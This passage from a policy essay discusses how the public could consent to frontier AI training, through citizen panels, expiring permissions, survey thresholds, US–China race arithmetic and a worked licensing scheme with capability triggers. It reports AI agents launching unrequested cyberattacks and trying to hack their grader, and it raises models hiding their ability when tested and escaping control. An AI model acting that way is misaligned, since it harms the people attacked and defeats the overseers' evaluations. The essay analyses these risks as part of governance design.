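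A standing council would be ready when a company applied. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would seat 100 representative Americans for two years, after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool that includes drafts by frontier AI companies. Choosing among drafts is faster than writing one, but it is open to Hansson's objection that people can only accept or refuse what others have designed. Experts from government and industry would also compile the members' training material, much as Target Malaria supplied most of what people in Bana knew about its mosquitoes. With a wider remit and independent teachers, the same council could decide on AI training runs. Two years is long enough for members to become competent, but they might also begin to think like the experts they meet every week.

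### Permission that expires

The public cannot opt out of an AI programme, but it could keep the power to withdraw its consent, as the hunters of Cambridge Bay do when they decide each year whether to support the sea-ice tests.

Whether permission to train expires by default matters a great deal. If it lasts until someone withdraws it, opponents have to organise, win a vote and overcome a company that has already spent billions. If it expires after a year, the company has to win the vote. Because most people are too busy to take part, a public with the same opinions might allow the work to continue under the first rule and stop it under the second.

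Withdrawing permission also achieves less the later it happens, and almost nothing once the company has published the model's weights. A law based on continuing consent would therefore need to require a separate, more demanding approval for publishing them.

### Measuring "strong public buy-in"

The best-known demand for public agreement is the October 2025 superintelligence statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". This prohibition could be lifted, unlike the Sanders and Casar ban. But the statement was only a few lines long and did not explain how to tell whether the public had bought in.

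The institute's own survey offers a rough starting point. If scientists reached a consensus that satisfied everyone who had wanted proof of safety first, about half of Americans would favour superhuman AI, 30% would oppose it, and the rest would give neither answer. Whether a five-to-three majority among those with a clear view counts as "strong" is a matter of choice, which somebody should make before seeing the result.

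A serious measurement would put a specific proposal to people who had heard the case for and against it. It might require 60% support in two random samples taken a year apart, so that a brief run of good news for the industry could not decide the result. With 1,000 people in each sample, support would have to reach about 63% to give reasonable confidence that the true figure was above 60%. Sampling each world region separately, and requiring at least half of each sample to support the proposal, would prevent enthusiastic respondents in Asia from outvoting worried ones in Europe, or the reverse.

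Companies could spend heavily to produce public "buy-in". Campaigning is a normal part of democracy, and banning it would be worse than allowing it. But in a vote on superintelligence, one side could afford far more advertising than the other, so opponents would need public money for the result to mean much. Even then, buy-in measured by survey would be evidence that people were willing, and a government would still have to give permission.

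### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow down frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more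 capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but companies would take longer to make each model safe. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are good enough for researchers to learn what goes wrong by studying them.

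The public has no formal part in any of these steps. The second, which Amodei calls "democratic coordination", is coordination among companies based in democracies. He writes that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate, which would help because every mechanism in the table needs time. He also writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", but that say would come after the decision to build it.

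Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and made the same promise about evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Politicians were less supportive. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

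Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees they work beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

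The first results support both sides. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who own shares in the company. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would be unlikely to publish that finding. However, METR could not require Anthropic to act on it, and most of METR's best evidence stayed secret. OpenAI, for its part, could decide how much of Altman's September promise of access to keep, because the promise was voluntary. It signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice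 of assessors but finds that the arrangement provides less access than Altman had promised.

### Whether waiting hands the lead to rivals

If American companies wait for the public's permission while Chinese companies carry on, the public may face the same dangers from a Chinese model it cannot influence. Amodei called this the "toughest dilemma" in his plan. In June he had told Good Morning America (2026) that he did not trust China to respect a pause.

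Chinese commentators have the reverse suspicion. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who thinks American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". This reading is not absurd, since Amodei combined his call with a demand for tighter controls on selling chips to China. The two governments made a small start at a summit in Washington in September, where they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither agreed to slow down.

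Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. These companies partly learn from American models, by training on their answers or stealing the methods behind them. Anthropic has argued that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power. If that lead puts America ahead of China in developing AI, America could use some of the extra time to ask the public for consent.

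Whether a leading developer can pause and stay ahead depends on the length of the pause, the size of its lead and the follower's speed. If the leader is *L* months ahead and pauses for *P* months, while the follower advances at a fraction *r* of its usual speed, the remaining lead is *L* − *rP* months.

| Lead before a four-month pause | Follower at full speed | Follower at half speed |
|---|---|---|
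| 6 months | 2 months ahead | 4 months ahead |
| 3 months | 1 month behind | 1 month ahead |

The argument about copying is weaker than the right-hand column suggests. During a pause, a follower can still learn from the leader's latest model, so it can keep catching up at close to full speed until it draws level and has nothing left to copy. Pausing may therefore erase most of America's lead without letting China get far in front. Even that is uncertain, because Chinese developers are not only copying. Their best models have traded places with America's in some rankings since early 2025, and Qi cites Stanford University's AI Index for a gap of just 2.7% between the two countries' best models.

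Computers don't have to sit idle for four months while the public is consulted. A mini-public can meet while the company is still building its data centre, and a legislature can set limits before anyone applies for a licence. Only a pause in the middle of a run directly delays training, and even a fairly small lead would leave room for a pause of a few weeks. A pause of several years would need an agreement with China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

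The importance of a lead over China also depends on which risk people fear most. Those who mainly fear that an authoritarian government will use AI to dominate others have a strong reason to want democracies ahead, while those who expect the first sufficiently powerful system to escape its makers' control have little reason to care who builds it. Voters could reasonably hear both arguments and consent to racing because of the rivalry with China, but the rivalry does not entitle a company to assume that they have consented.

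### One training run, decision by decision

Suppose Congress has passed a law on frontier training, and an American company wants to train a model well beyond its current one.

The law begins with a panel of 200 people chosen by lot, who meet over four weekends each year. They hear from developers and their critics, patients hoping for cures, and people who expect to lose their jobs. An independent body writes the briefing. The panel decides how much risk of catastrophe the country should accept from frontier AI over the coming year, and it may decide that there should be no new runs.

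This year the panel accepts one chance in 1,000 for all American developers together. If they plan ten runs, each can carry about one chance in 10,000. A shared annual limit keeps repeated small risks from adding up to a large one within the year. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues give an example of a possible rule that would limit companies to a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that limit would run an 11% risk over a year and a 45% risk over five. It would reach Aaronson's 2% in about two months, compared with twenty years under the panel's limit.

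Congress then votes on the panel's limit. It can change the limit only by a recorded vote and only for reasons already set in law, such as a military emergency. That would put the process at Level 2 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, higher than any exercise an AI company has run.

Nobody can measure one chance in 10,000, so a licensing agency has to translate it into conditions that people can check. The company must protect the weights against theft, hand over saved copies of the model for testing every two weeks, and stop at a defined capability level. Evaluators work inside the company, but the agency assigns them and an industry levy funds their pay, which answers part of Karpf's objection. The agency grants the licence and the run begins. Refusing the licence would have done everyone less harm than stopping the run later, since there would have been no model to steal and the company would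 not have paid for the computing.

To decide whether a model triggers the pause, the evaluators use 100 secret tasks in AI research. The panel was worried about a model that could do half of them unaided, so the law sets the threshold at 40 to allow for chance. If the tasks are independent, a model with a true success rate of 50% would score below 40 only about 2% of the time. The lower threshold also produces false alarms, because a model with a true rate of 40% would trigger the pause about half the time.

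The calculation relies on the model performing at its full ability, which it might not do if it detected the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure. The licence therefore has a second trigger based only on the amount of computing power. This is a cruder guide to danger, but evaluators can count chips and hours however the model behaves. Lifland and colleagues similarly accept a cruder measure that is hard to fake when they suggest that companies should automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

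In the seventh week the model completes 43 tasks. The company saves the weights and stops training. It is not allowed to use the model for its own research, and the evaluators have a month to investigate. The panel then returns for a weekend to hear what the evaluators found, including any disagreement among them.

| Decision | Who makes it | What happens if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Start the run | The agency, within limits from the panel and Congress | Nobody trains the model |
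| Continue after the pause | The panel, unless Congress overrules it | The weights stay locked away or the company deletes them |
| Use the model inside the company | The agency, on the evaluators' advice | Staff may only test it |
| Release it | The agency, with a separate vote of the panel on publishing the weights | The company keeps it, or offers only an online service |
| Train the next model | A new panel, after a review | The company continues to sell what it has |

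The panel allows the run to continue with more frequent tests. Six months after release, a new panel reviews whether the evaluators missed anything, whether officials kept to the limits and whether the promised benefits arrived. The company cannot begin its next run until that review is over, and having already bought the chips does not count in its favor.

This is much more than anyone has now. People would be asked before it was too late, and they would have something real to refuse. It would still not be informed consent, because someone who voted against every run would face the same risk as everyone else. It is more plausibly collective consent, but nearly all Americans would have no part in it beyond electing Congress and having an equal chance in a lottery. For everyone outside the panel, its verdict is at best hypothetical consent. A referendum on the law itself would help, because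 people would then have agreed to the procedure, as the flat owners did when they bought their homes.

The panel would also depend on experts for the most important number, the estimate of risk. If half the evaluators put the risk at one in a million and the other half at one in fifty, 200 lay people would have no good way under the law to tell who is right. They could insist on the more cautious estimate, but then a single pessimistic evaluator might hold Hansson's veto. Some of the evidence would have to remain secret, for the same reasons that Anthropic redacted METR's report. The panel could examine it in private, but the rest of the public would have to trust the panel.

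The largest gap is that people outside the United States would have no say in any of these decisions, even though a farmer in Burkina Faso would be as exposed to a global catastrophe as a farmer in Kansas. Congress could invite foreign members onto the panel or promise to consult other governments before a run resumes. But foreign members would have no right to their seats, and Congress could remove them the first time they voted no.
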